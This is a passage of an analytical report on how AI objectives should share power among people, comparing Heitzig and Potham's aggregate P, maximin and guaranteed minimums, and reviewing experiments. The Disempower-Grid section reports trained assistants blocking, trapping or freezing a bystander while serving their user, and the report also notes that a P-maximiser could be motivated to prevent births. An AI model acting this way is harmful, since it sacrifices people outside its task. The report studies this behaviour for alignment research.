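Each person adds a term to the sum, and one can think of this term as their disempowerment. It is 1 for someone with no choices and approaches zero as their power grows. P rises as the sum falls. When ξ = 1, a person's term is one divided by the number of goals they can reliably attain, so it halves with each extra bit.

In A = (3, 6, 8, 9), the terms are 1/8, 1/64, 1/256 and 1/512. The first person accounts for 85% of the sum and the fourth for about 1%. In B, where everyone has 3.1 bits, each term is 0.117. P is 2.77 for A and 1.10 for B, so the system ranks A higher even though its least powerful person has slightly less power than anyone in B.

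The formula can still require a lot from powerful people. To raise the first person in A from 3 bits to 3.1, the system would take up to 2.4 bits from the fourth if necessary, leaving that person with 97 of 512 goals. A threshold of 3 bits would not require this. But unlike maximin, the formula limits the sacrifice. If one person has 3 bits and everyone else has 9, the others can lose at most 64 bits in total for each bit the first person gains, however many of them share the loss. In general, the limit is 2^(ξ × gap) bits lost per bit gained, where the gap is the difference in bits between the person who gains and those who lose.

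### The conditions behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they think any aggregate should meet. P must depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are. It must change continuously and rise whenever anyone gains power. They also adopt separability, which they call independence. Together with a further condition, disempowerment focus, these conditions imply that P has the form F(Σ f(I_i)), where f and F are increasing functions.

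Disempowerment focus requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. The function f must therefore approach zero as power grows, and since f always increases, it is negative everywhere. A plain sum of bits violates this condition, because one person with unlimited power would make the total infinite however little power everyone else had.

Delay invariance narrows the choice further. Suppose an obstacle multiplies everyone's capability for every goal by the same factor. Heitzig and Potham require that this should not change how outcomes rank. Because power is a logarithm, a common factor γ takes the same number of bits, −ζ log2 γ, from each person. If ζ = 2 and every capability halves, everyone loses 2 bits. The ranking must therefore stay the same when everyone loses an equal number of bits, and only three kinds of function have this property:

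- f(I) = 2^(ξI), which adds up everyone's attainable goals when ξ = 1
- f(I) = I, which adds up everyone's bits
- f(I) = −2^(−ξI), the function in P

Heitzig and Potham offer two conditions, either of which excludes the sums of goals and bits. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when a more powerful person passes some power to a less powerful one without ending up with less power than them. Limited trade-off requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.

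The proof seems to need neither. Disempowerment focus already excludes both sums, because neither levels off as one person's power grows. Heitzig and Potham do not point this out, but it means that anyone who accepts the earlier conditions is committed to inequality aversion. Those conditions include the apparently modest claim that someone with unlimited power should add nothing.

The last condition is that, for a population of one person, independent areas of life should contribute additively to P. This determines the outer logarithm, which does not affect the ranking.

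A result about income that doesn't involve delay leads to the same ranking. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) imagine two people with equal incomes and ask how much one may have to lose so that the other can gain without limit. They prove that, among rules that add up some function of each person's income, only one family always protects a fixed fraction of income when one other person gains, and another fixed fraction when two others gain. Replacing income with the number of attainable goals gives the ranking produced by P. At ξ = 1, a person keeps at least half their goals when one other person gains and at least a third when two do.

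### A person's last choice

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets ξ = 1 to discourage a system from "taking away a person's last binary choice" by reducing their power from 1 bit to 0. No gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for that loss.

Their later paper generalises this in Corollary 4.1. Taking one person from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up by raising k others from 1 bit each, to any level, if

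k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The proof compares the sum before and after the change. Before, k + 1 people have 1 bit each and contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person with no power contributes 1, and the others contribute a positive amount however powerful they become. If (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, the sum must rise, so P must fall.

At ξ = 1 the guarantee covers only one other person. With two others, the system would take away someone's last choice if that raised each of the others from 1 bit to more than 2 (from two goals to more than four). Protecting the last choice against 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33. The paper doesn't give this figure, but it follows directly from the corollary.

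The same reasoning applies at any level of power. If everyone starts with the same number of bits, no gain to k others can make up for one person's loss of d bits as long as k ≤ 2^(ξd) − 1. With ξ = 1 and everyone starting at 3 bits, gains to seven others can never justify taking all 3 bits from one person, but gains to eight others can if each rises above 6 bits. In a world where everyone has 3 bits, the system would take all of one person's power to give each of 8 billion others slightly more than a billionth of a bit.

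This condition does not depend on the starting level, so the last bit gets no extra protection against gains by people who start with the same power. Someone falling from 10 bits to 9 is as protected against others with 10 bits as someone falling from 1 to 0 is against others with 1 bit. The last bit is better protected only against people who have more, because their gains count for less. At ξ = 1, at least 257 people with 9 bits would have to gain power to outweigh one person's loss of the last bit.

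Fleurbaey and Zambrano regard a related feature of this kind of function as a serious disadvantage. When the function is applied directly to income, one person can lose at most a constant amount for another's gain, so anyone with less than that amount can lose everything. For power at ξ = 1, the amount is 1 bit, so someone with 0.9 bits could lose all of it if one other person rose from 0.9 bits to 4.

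### Rights and weights

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong inequality aversion may seem extreme, and give Corollary 4.1 as an example, but they think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it. They cite Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), whose *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* represents a structure of rights as game forms. A game form specifies what each person may do and which outcome follows from each combination of choices.

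This supports the corollary only in part. A game form can give someone a particular choice, such as whether to accept an operation, and the choice remains theirs no matter how many people would benefit from overriding it. P protects how many options someone has, regardless of which options they are, and this protection fails once enough people would benefit from reducing that number. If an outcome gives everyone more bits, P ranks it higher even when it takes away a choice that someone regards as theirs by right.

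The economist Amartya Sen identified a similar conflict, which Suzumura describes in *Welfarism, Individual Rights, and Procedural Fairness* as a clash between individual rights and the Pareto principle. That principle holds that society should prefer an outcome if everyone prefers it. If even unanimous preferences can conflict with rights, we have little reason to expect maximizing a sum to protect those rights. A strict floor is closer to a right because benefits to others cannot outweigh it, but it still guarantees only an amount of power, not any particular choice.

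Surveys about income suggest that many people would not choose an extreme ξ. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite average inequality-aversion coefficients of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. If people felt the same way about attainable goals as about income, these coefficients would correspond to ξ = 1.9, which protects a person's last choice against two others, and ξ = 2.27, which protects it against three.

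The surveys asked how much money society may waste when moving it from richer people to poorer ones. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think that asking how much one person may lose for another's unlimited gain would push people towards stronger aversion. For power, that loss is at most 1/ξ bits, so someone who thinks nobody should have to lose more than half their goals, or one bit, would set ξ at 1 or higher. But the permissible loss grows with the number of beneficiaries, which people who have only one in mind may not realise. With 8 billion beneficiaries and ξ = 1, it is almost 33 bits.

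### Turning the dial towards maximin

As ξ falls towards zero, the ranking approaches the one produced by adding up bits. As it rises, the least powerful person increasingly determines the result. The earlier bounds on P show how quickly this happens. If m is the lowest power among n people, they become

m − (log2 n)/ξ ≤ P/ξ ≤ m

With four people, P/ξ is within 2 bits of the minimum when ξ = 1 and within a tenth of a bit when ξ = 20. It approaches the minimum as ξ grows. If two outcomes have the same lowest figure, those terms cancel in the comparison and the ranking depends on the next lowest. So for any two outcomes, a large enough ξ gives the same ranking as leximin.

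The next table applies the formula to the two examples. The last column gives the number of others, each starting with 1 bit, whose gains can never make up for the loss of one person's last bit.

| ξ | P/ξ for A | P/ξ for B | A or B | C, D or E | Others covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 1.10 | A | E | 1 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 2.10 | A | D | 3 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.90 | A | D | 1,023 |
| 21 | 3.00 | 3.005 | B | D | 2.1 million |
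| 33 | 3.00 | 3.04 | B | D | 8.6 billion |

B overtakes A at a ξ of about 20. In the unattainable-threshold example, P at ξ = 1 is −0.33 for C = (0, 3, 3, 8), 0.19 for D = (2, 2, 2, 3) and 0.32 for E = (1, 2.5, 3, 9), so the system picks E. It switches to D at a ξ of about 1.23. With ξ between 1.23 and 20, the system therefore makes the same choice as maximin when somebody must fall below 3 bits, but does not sacrifice everyone else's power for the first person's last tenth of a bit.

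This range looks attractive for four people, but it does not solve the problem for a whole population. Suppose one person has 3 bits and 8 billion others have 9. At ξ = 33, the value that keeps a person's last choice from being taken to benefit that many others, the system would reduce all the others to just over 4 bits to give the first person a tenth of a bit. Each would lose about 496 of 512 goals. At ξ = 1, the system would take only about 6 bits from them in total for the same gain, but a minute benefit to each of them would justify taking everything from the first person. Designers can therefore choose ξ to favor the first person or the others, but no value protects both in a population this large.

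How strictly the system follows the ranking matters too. Heitzig and Potham want it to choose better outcomes more often, but not always, in case the measure is wrong. In a one-off choice with η = 1 and a strength of maximisation of 5, the value they used in a small simulated world, the system would be about 328 times as likely to choose A as B. Among C, D and E, it would choose E 57% of the time, D 37% and C 6%. Choosing C would leave somebody with no choices when the system could have given everyone at least 2 bits. A designer who wants the benefits of randomness without this risk could exclude the worst outcomes first, but that would amount to adding a floor.

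### Which conditions a threshold breaks

Rules with a fixed threshold share some of P's properties. A sum of shortfalls satisfies disempowerment focus in a stronger form, because people with at least τ bits add nothing to it. It also satisfies limited trade-off, because if two people are exactly at a threshold of 3 bits and one falls to 2, no gain to the other can reduce the total shortfall.

But a fixed threshold conflicts with delay invariance. In an invented example with two people and τ = 3, the outcome (3, 3) has a total shortfall of 0 and (2, 8) has a total shortfall of 1, so the system prefers (3, 3). If an obstacle then takes 2 bits from everyone, the outcomes become (1, 1), with a shortfall of 4, and (0, 6), with a shortfall of 3. The system now prefers (0, 6), even though the differences between people and between outcomes have not changed. Under P at ξ = 1, (3, 3) ranks higher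 before the obstacle and (1, 1) ranks higher after it.

Squaring the shortfalls keeps the ranking stable in this example but not in general. For instance, (2.4, 2.4) ranks above (2, 8) because its total is 0.72 rather than 1. If everyone loses 1 bit, the order reverses, because (1.4, 1.4) has a total of 5.12 and (1, 7) has a total of 4.

The lexicographic objective, which secures the floor before considering the secondary aim, also violates the condition. It picks A over B when its secondary aim is total power. But if everyone loses 1 bit, the two outcomes become (2, 5, 7, 8) and (2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1), and the system switches to the equal distribution. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day and ζ = 2, delaying all of everyone's goals by about five weeks is enough to cause the switch.

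Indifference above the threshold violates another condition, that P rise whenever anyone gains power. With a threshold of τ = 3 bits, a person adds nothing to the sum of shortfalls whether they have 3 bits or 9. Designers can restore this condition by using total power as the secondary aim, but the ranking is then no longer continuous. The outcome (2.999, 100) ranks below (3, 3), while (3, 100) ranks above it, so an arbitrarily small increase in the first person's power can move the unequal outcome from worse to better.

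### Whether the amount of power should matter

These violations count against a threshold only if the conditions suit the problem. Delay invariance makes P depend on differences in bits, regardless of the level at which they occur. Someone worried about people losing control altogether may think the level is what matters.

At ξ = 1, the system would take 2.4 bits from someone with 9 to raise someone else from 3 bits to 3.1. It would also take 2.4 bits from someone with 26 to raise someone else from 20 bits to 20.1. In the second case, the person who gains already has over a million attainable goals, while the other falls from 67 million to about 13 million. Protecting people from disempowerment does not seem to require this second trade, and a threshold would not require it.

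Some of the threshold's reversals are also worse than others. When the lexicographic objective switches from A to B after everyone loses a bit, it gives the least powerful person more priority because that person now has less than enough. That seems reasonable, even if the sacrifice it requires is not. The reversal from (3, 3) to (0, 6) is much worse, since the system leaves one person with no choice just when everyone has less. This happens because the objective adds up shortfalls without giving extra weight to large ones, and a designer can fix that without accepting delay invariance.

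The best argument for delay invariance is practical, because it stops arbitrary measurement choices, such as how finely engineers divide goals, from affecting the ranking. But it also means that no amount of power can count as enough in the ranking.

Delay invariance does not quite fit Heitzig and Potham's own measure, either. They require some goal to hold already in every state, and a delay cannot reduce a person's capability for a goal they have already attained. People with many options therefore lose more bits from a delay than people with few. Suppose ζ = 2, one of each person's goals already holds, and a delay halves their capability for all the others. Someone with eight certain goals falls from 3 bits to 1.46, a loss of 1.54, while someone with 256 falls from 8 bits to 6.02, a loss of 1.98. The condition is at best an approximation, and it is least accurate for the people P is supposed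 to protect most.

The requirement that P rise with everyone's power is easier to defend. When the traffic system in the previous section reduces A to (3, 3, 3, 3), P at ξ = 1 falls from 2.77 to 1. But P gives the most powerful people little protection. Reducing only the fourth person's power from 9 bits to 8 lowers P by 0.02, so if designers combined P with another aim, a small improvement in that aim could outweigh the loss of half of someone's goals.

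Under disempowerment focus, every additional person with finite power lowers P, because each adds a positive term to the sum. Adding someone with 9 bits to A lowers P from 2.77 to 2.75, even though the newcomer has more options than anyone but the fourth person. Adding the same person would not change a sum of shortfalls. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings. A system maximising P over a changing population could have a reason to prevent births, so designers would again have to fix in advance which people the objective covers.

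### Jumps, manipulation, errors and checks

P has a clear advantage near the threshold because priority does not drop suddenly there. At ξ = 1, a small gain for someone with 2.99 bits counts only 1.4% more than the same gain for someone with 3.01 bits.

The sudden drop at a threshold makes manipulation worthwhile. The counting rule rewards a company for moving people from 2.9 bits to 3, whereas P at ξ = 1 gives about seven times as much credit for giving that tenth of a bit to someone with 0 instead. The people being counted also have a reason to manipulate a threshold. Someone with 3.1 bits who passes as having 2.9 gains priority over everyone who has enough, whereas under P the same deception increases the weight of their gains by only 15%.

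P is open to manipulation in a different place, among the least powerful people. They dominate the sum, so a company can raise P most by overstating their power or leaving them out. Removing the first person from E raises P from 0.32 to 1.72. If that person has died, the system should therefore keep counting them at 0 bits, at least when it could have prevented the death. Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful thinking", in which flaws in training produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour. Such a model could raise P or make everyone appear to have 3 bits, and no one could detect the error from either rule's figures alone.

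A threshold and P are also sensitive to different measurement errors. With a threshold, errors matter near τ but not far from it. If the system records someone's 0 bits as 1, it still counts them as having too little. Under P at ξ = 1, that mistake halves the person's term and could send help elsewhere. But an error of a tenth of a bit, which can create or remove a claim near a threshold, changes the term by only about 7%. This advantage disappears as ξ rises. At ξ = 33, the same error changes the term by a factor of almost ten, so the ranking may depend mainly on whose power the system has underestimated most.

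A threshold is much easier for the public to check than P. If the guarantee describes a life with certain freedoms, people can compare it with their own lives and complain when something is missing. A court or regulator can examine the complaint without knowing how much power everyone else has. P describes the whole population in one number, and very different distributions can have the same score. B and (1.12, 9, 9, 9) both score 1.10 at ξ = 1, although everyone in B has more than 3 bits and one person in the other distribution has little more than a single choice between two goals.

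Regulators could ask for each person's term as well as the total. The terms would show that the first person accounts for nearly all the disempowerment in (1.12, 9, 9, 9), but regulators would still need a standard for individuals to judge whether anyone had violated that person's rights. A company could use P to decide whom to help and also publish how many people fall below a threshold. Outsiders could then check the result without the threshold becoming the system's only aim.

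### Building a minimum into a smooth formula

For income, Fleurbaey and Zambrano suggest combining the two ideas through preferences that start from a protected minimum and safeguard a larger fraction of a person's income the less that person has. As an illustration invented for this report, we could protect a minimum level of power by giving each person a penalty of 1/(I − 2) and minimising the total. The penalty grows without limit as a person's power falls towards 2 bits and shrinks gradually as it rises.

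A's total penalty is 1.56 and B's is 3.64, so the system keeps A. Unlike P, the formula guarantees that someone who starts with 3 bits keeps more than 2, however many other people would gain. Eight billion others with 3 bits each could still justify reducing that person to almost 2 bits, because their gains could remove a total penalty of up to 8 billion.

The system would again impose enormous sacrifices on others when someone is near the minimum. Raising a person from 2.01 bits to 2.011 reduces the penalty by 9.1, and the system would reduce ten people from 9 bits to 3 to achieve that. A smaller penalty would not solve the problem, because any continuous penalty that no number of other people's gains can outweigh must grow without limit as someone approaches the minimum, and so must become arbitrarily steep. The formula also cannot rank outcomes in which someone has 2 bits or less, as in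 C, D and E, so designers would still need a separate rule for people whom the system cannot bring above the minimum.

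## Experiments on guaranteed minimums and on assistants that lack them

So far, this comparison of the rules has relied on argument and arithmetic. Experiments can help answer two questions that those methods can't settle: which rule people choose when they don't know who will end up worst off, and how often an AI assistant reduces someone's power when nothing in its objective protects that person.

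### Choosing an income rule behind the veil

Rawls expected people behind the veil of ignorance to make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise average utility. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argued that no single thinker can predict what a group of different people would choose, so they had students make the choice in a laboratory.

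In the basic experiment, five students read about several principles for distributing income. One maximised the lowest income and another maximised the average. A third maximised the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and a fourth did so while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The group then discussed the principles, for about 25 minutes on average, and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select an income distribution, gave each student a random place in it and paid them accordingly. If the students could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. The students therefore had money at stake but could not favour their own position.

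Only one of the 81 groups that made a choice maximised the lowest income, and ten maximised the average. Most of the other 70 chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor, while a few limited the range of incomes. The students saw the floor as a safety net, and once it was in place they wanted to keep people's incentives to produce. The lexicographic objective has the same order of priorities.

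Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to make maximin more attractive. In one version, they lowered the worst incomes and raised the best ones. In another, they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. They also ran a version that never mentioned justice, in case students were trying to please the experimenters. Only one group in all these experiments chose maximin.

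The preference for a floor also held across different societies. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa repeated the initial experiments in Warsaw under a communist government, and the floor was the most common choice, as it was in Manitoba, Maryland and Florida. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but the experimenters had asked them to vote after five minutes. All 76 groups that needed a unanimous decision and had no such time limit reached one.

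The participants were students playing for small sums, so the results are limited evidence of what people would choose for their whole lives. The unanimity requirement may also have favoured a guaranteed minimum, because a student who wanted maximin and another who wanted the highest average could both accept it as a compromise, even if neither ranked it first. The experiments are therefore better evidence that groups can agree on a guaranteed minimum than that each person thinks it is the fairest rule.

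### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose principles for an AI system. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, those who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles that prioritise the worst-off, and to endorse such principles on reflection. This was true both in a game described to participants and in an immersive one.

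They traced the difference to greater concern for fairness, not to political views or attitudes to risk. Harsanyi objected that maximin is an unreasonably cautious way to make decisions under uncertainty. But if people behind the veil help the worst-off because it seems fair, showing them that maximin is too cautious would not change their minds.

These results are compatible with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer, whose groups almost never chose maximin, because several rules can prioritise the worst-off. Help can go first to the person who has least under maximin, under Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P, and under a guaranteed minimum that someone has not yet reached. These rules differ in when that help should stop and how much others may lose to provide it. Weidinger and colleagues show that the veil makes people more willing to prioritise the worst-off, while Frohlich and Oppenheimer's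 income experiments suggest that most groups would limit that priority.

In an interview with PsyPost (2023), the researchers said their study, which concerned an AI assistant in a harvesting task, gave only a partial answer. They wanted to know whether people would choose differently for other uses of AI and whether the results would hold in more regions and cultures.

### From income to control

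People might not choose the same rule for power as for income. In the income experiments, the worst result for a student was a small payment, with no loss of freedom. Someone who loses control over their life may be unable to regain it, so people might demand a higher floor for power, or even choose maximin.

Teng, Wang and Yang tested a reading of Rawls that depends on this kind of loss. On this reading, losing primary goods, the things such as liberties and opportunities that people need whatever their plans, is so harmful that people behind the veil would do as much as possible for the least advantaged, so that everyone has the means they need. Teng and colleagues therefore imposed a large penalty on participants who lost these goods. An experiment on power could do something similar, for example by excluding from later rounds anyone who loses all their options. The reading fits a threshold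 at least as well as maximin, because a person can reach the point where they have the means they need.

The groups kept the income floor modest partly to preserve incentives to work, which taxing high earners to pay for a generous floor can weaken. This concern may also matter less for power, because giving someone the right to appeal a decision does not usually make other people work less. But people can use power against one another more directly than income, so groups might want a ceiling on power even though few wanted to limit the range of incomes.

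Participants would also need to understand what they were distributing. Most people know roughly what a sum of money buys, but few could say whether 3 bits of power is a lot. Experimenters could let them play a game in which some positions have two doors to choose from and others have 64, then ask the group to choose a rule before assigning positions. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* is more relevant to power than the income studies are, because it concerns the choice of voting rules before people know which outcomes they will want. However, a voting rule distributes control over a shared decision and determines little about how much control each person has over their own life.

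### When an assistant serves only its user

Most evidence about how AI systems affect people's power comes from small simulated worlds. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the same space. It gives the everyday example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which unintentionally makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to organise their own work.

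They measure power with a variant of empowerment that uses a person's actual behaviour in place of the maximum over all ways of acting. They add up this figure over an episode, giving less weight to later steps, and call the result J. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

J(bystander, reference assistant) − J(bystander, trained assistant) > 0

The reference assistant works in the same environment with the same people. It is a baseline, like the reference policies considered earlier for setting a threshold.

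Yang and colleagues also prove when such a loss must occur. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant's average action, it gives the user more empowerment and the bystander less. Suppose the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant does. The bystander loses overall if the harm from the extra trade-offs exceeds the most the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. For instance, ten extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits take away 2 bits. If the other differences give back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits.

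The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which limit everything that might offset the harm. It is useful because it shows that the loss depends on how often the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense, rather than on how many chances to do so the room contains.

### What happened in the grids

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears elsewhere when they succeed. The assistant can move the boxes, which block anyone whose path they occupy. Its objective never includes the bystander.

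The main experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts on 5×5 grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The simplest had a body and could push boxes next to it. The second could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time, and the fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues trained one version of each kind to maximise the user's empowerment, which does not require knowing what the user wants, and another to infer the user's goal and help them reach it.

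The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the objectives were large and statistically significant for the two stronger assistants but could easily be due to chance for the two weaker ones, even though the layouts were the same. The objective therefore mattered more when the assistant had more ways to affect the bystander.

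Greater capability sometimes reduced harm. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56% to 31% once they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants had more ways to help the user, so they got in the bystander's way less often.

The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues think an assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference that it could remove by freezing the bystander. When calculating the user's options, an assistant maximising empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

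In the layouts with the greatest losses, the assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and blocked it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because the user's goal never appeared there and so the assistant had nothing to gain from moving the box. A rule against reducing anyone's current power would not have helped this bystander, but a guaranteed minimum of power for each person would have required the assistant to move the box if it could.

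### What the percentages measure

The 27–96% range measures how often an assistant would violate a floor set at the level of control a bystander has under the reference assistant. Any loss relative to that level counts, whether it is a hundredth of a bit or all of the bystander's control. The share of bystanders who would have fallen below a fixed threshold, such as 3 bits, could be higher or lower.

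The reference assistant also complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues describe it as giving no assistance, but it acts at random, so it still moves boxes and, if it has the ability, sometimes freezes the bystander. This lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet and may explain part of the 27%. An assistant that does nothing would be a useful second reference.

Their estimate of empowerment leaves out some threats. It looks three steps ahead and measures how much a person's first action affects where they end up, assuming that everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random. If the trained assistant plans to freeze the bystander on the next step, the estimate doesn't include that plan. It reflects the assistant's behavior only through the situations that arise during the episode. Heitzig and Potham's measure would include the plan, because it depends on what the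 assistant will do later.

The layouts are also not a random sample of shared spaces, because the generator starts the user where boxes can trap them, so the user often needs help. The simulated people follow fixed path-planning rules and never adapt to an assistant that keeps getting in their way. Yang and colleagues present the grids as a controlled test, not as a model of any particular workplace or home.

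### Adding the bystander to the objective

The most obvious remedy is to count the bystander's power too. Yang and colleagues tried this by training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 more layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal.

In 106 of these layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. It also led the bystander to reach more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Yang and colleagues note that someone still has to decide how much weight each person should get. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowded space.

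This experiment comes closest to testing a rule for sharing power, but its joint objective is a plain sum, which guarantees neither person a minimum. The results show that including the bystander often helps, but not what effect a guaranteed minimum would have.

### A robot that opens a door

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham ran a small test of their objective. A simulated human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that the human could not open. The robot did not know which square the human wanted, so its objective treated every open square as a possible goal. The robot received reward only for increasing the human's power, not for fetching the key or opening the door.

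In training, the robot first learned a model of how the human would pursue each possible goal, assuming that the human expected the worst from the robot. It then learned which of its own actions gave the human more power over time. Heitzig and Potham used ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and repeated the training with five random seeds. Each time, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so that the human could pass.

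This is encouraging evidence that the power measure can produce useful help without information about what a person wants. But it cannot tell us how an AI system should share power, because there was only one person. For one person with power I, the formula for P becomes

P = −log2 2^(−ξI) = ξI

Because there is only one human, the lowest power in the population and the total power are both I. Maximin, adding up bits and maximising P therefore rank every state in the same order, whatever the value of ξ. In the 2025 version of the objective, ξ still affects how the robot trades power between times and between possible futures, but there are no trades between people for it to affect. A floor would differ only by letting the robot stop helping once the human had reached the threshold.

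The test also used only one map. A robot that knew the human wanted the square behind the door would have had good reason to act the same way, so the behaviour does not show which objective produced it. Heitzig and Potham called for tests in large environments with many agents, including real people. Their 2026 paper focuses on theory and leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

### The missing comparison

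No published experiment appears to have given an AI system a power floor for each person, or compared one with maximin and P in the same environments. The basic test could be very small, with three people in separate rooms divided into cells. Each person can reach any cell in their own room, and each reachable cell counts as one attainable goal. Ignoring walking time, someone with eight cells has 3 bits of power. The first person has either seven or eight cells, and the other two have 16 each. The assistant has a key it can use once, either to open a cupboard that adds one cell to the first person's room or to open a door that joins the other two rooms, giving each of those people 32 cells.

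With a threshold of 3 bits, total power as the secondary aim and ξ = 1, the rules choose as follows.

| First person's room | Floor | Maximin | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cells | joins the rooms | opens the cupboard | joins the rooms |
| 7 cells | opens the cupboard | opens the cupboard | joins the rooms |

These two invented layouts distinguish the three rules. With eight cells, the first person already has enough power, so the floor leaves the assistant free to help the others. With seven, the first person is 0.19 bits short, so the floor requires the assistant to help them. Under P, the assistant joins the rooms in both layouts at ξ = 1 but makes the same choices as under maximin at ξ = 3, so an experiment should try several values of ξ.

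A perfect assistant's choice here follows from arithmetic, but an experiment could show how often the rules conflict in ordinary layouts and whether a trained assistant follows the rule its designers chose. Researchers could extend Disempower-Grid to four people and train assistants with each objective, keeping the layouts, power measure and models of human behaviour the same. They would also need larger grids, because a person on a 5×5 grid can have at most log2 25, or about 4.6 bits, of power. The fourth person in allocation A has 512 attainable goals, which would require a grid of at least 23×23.

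Experiments should include both layouts where everyone can reach the threshold and layouts where that is impossible. In layouts small enough to solve exactly, researchers could check whether a bad outcome comes from the rule itself or from a failure to learn it. This check is especially important for a floor, because lexicographic objectives are hard to learn.

The secondary aim, which a system with a floor pursues once everyone has enough power, could also bias the comparison. If that aim is to serve the user, while the other systems keep working on people's power, the user will probably do better with the floor system. That advantage would come more from the extra aim than from how the rules share power. Researchers could run the comparison once with total power as the secondary aim and once with the user's task. In the run with the user's task, they could also add that task, with a weight,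 to the other systems' objectives.

For each layout, experimenters should record the lowest power anyone has at any time, how far each person falls below the threshold, and how many bits others lose for each bit the worst-off person gains. They should also record the power of people above the threshold, because a system with a floor may reduce them to the minimum. The version with freezing would test this well. At a discount factor of 0.99 and with ζ = 2, one three-step freeze reduces a bystander's power by at most about 0.09 bits, but freezing them whenever they move could take away nearly all of it. A floor would let the assistant keep freezing the bystander until their power fell to 3 bits.

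The results may depend on how researchers measure power. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared three measures: empowerment, goal-based power, and how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. The measures agreed on the best state about half the time. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with a second measure. To check whether higher scores mean that people achieve more, they could also compare how often people reach their goals with the rate expected by chance.

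Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Yang and colleagues trained one assistant in one layout in about three minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, training assistants in 400 layouts, with six objectives per layout and five random seeds per objective, would take 25 days on one card. Calculating goal-based power for four people would take longer, but researchers could run many layouts at once.

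Researchers need faster ways to estimate power in larger and more realistic worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) links an agent's empowerment to the number of skills it can carry out from its current state. When trained to reach states from which it could use many skills, an agent learned to build a house in Crafter, a survival game. The agent increased its own empowerment, so researchers would still have to adapt the method to estimate and compare different people's power.

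Real participants could eventually replace the simulated people. They could choose the assistant's rule and the level of any guaranteed minimum before learning which room they would get, then play several rounds under that rule. If they chose a guaranteed minimum, researchers could make it harder to meet and see when the group lowered it. Researchers could also ask whoever got the smallest room whether the minimum still seemed like enough.
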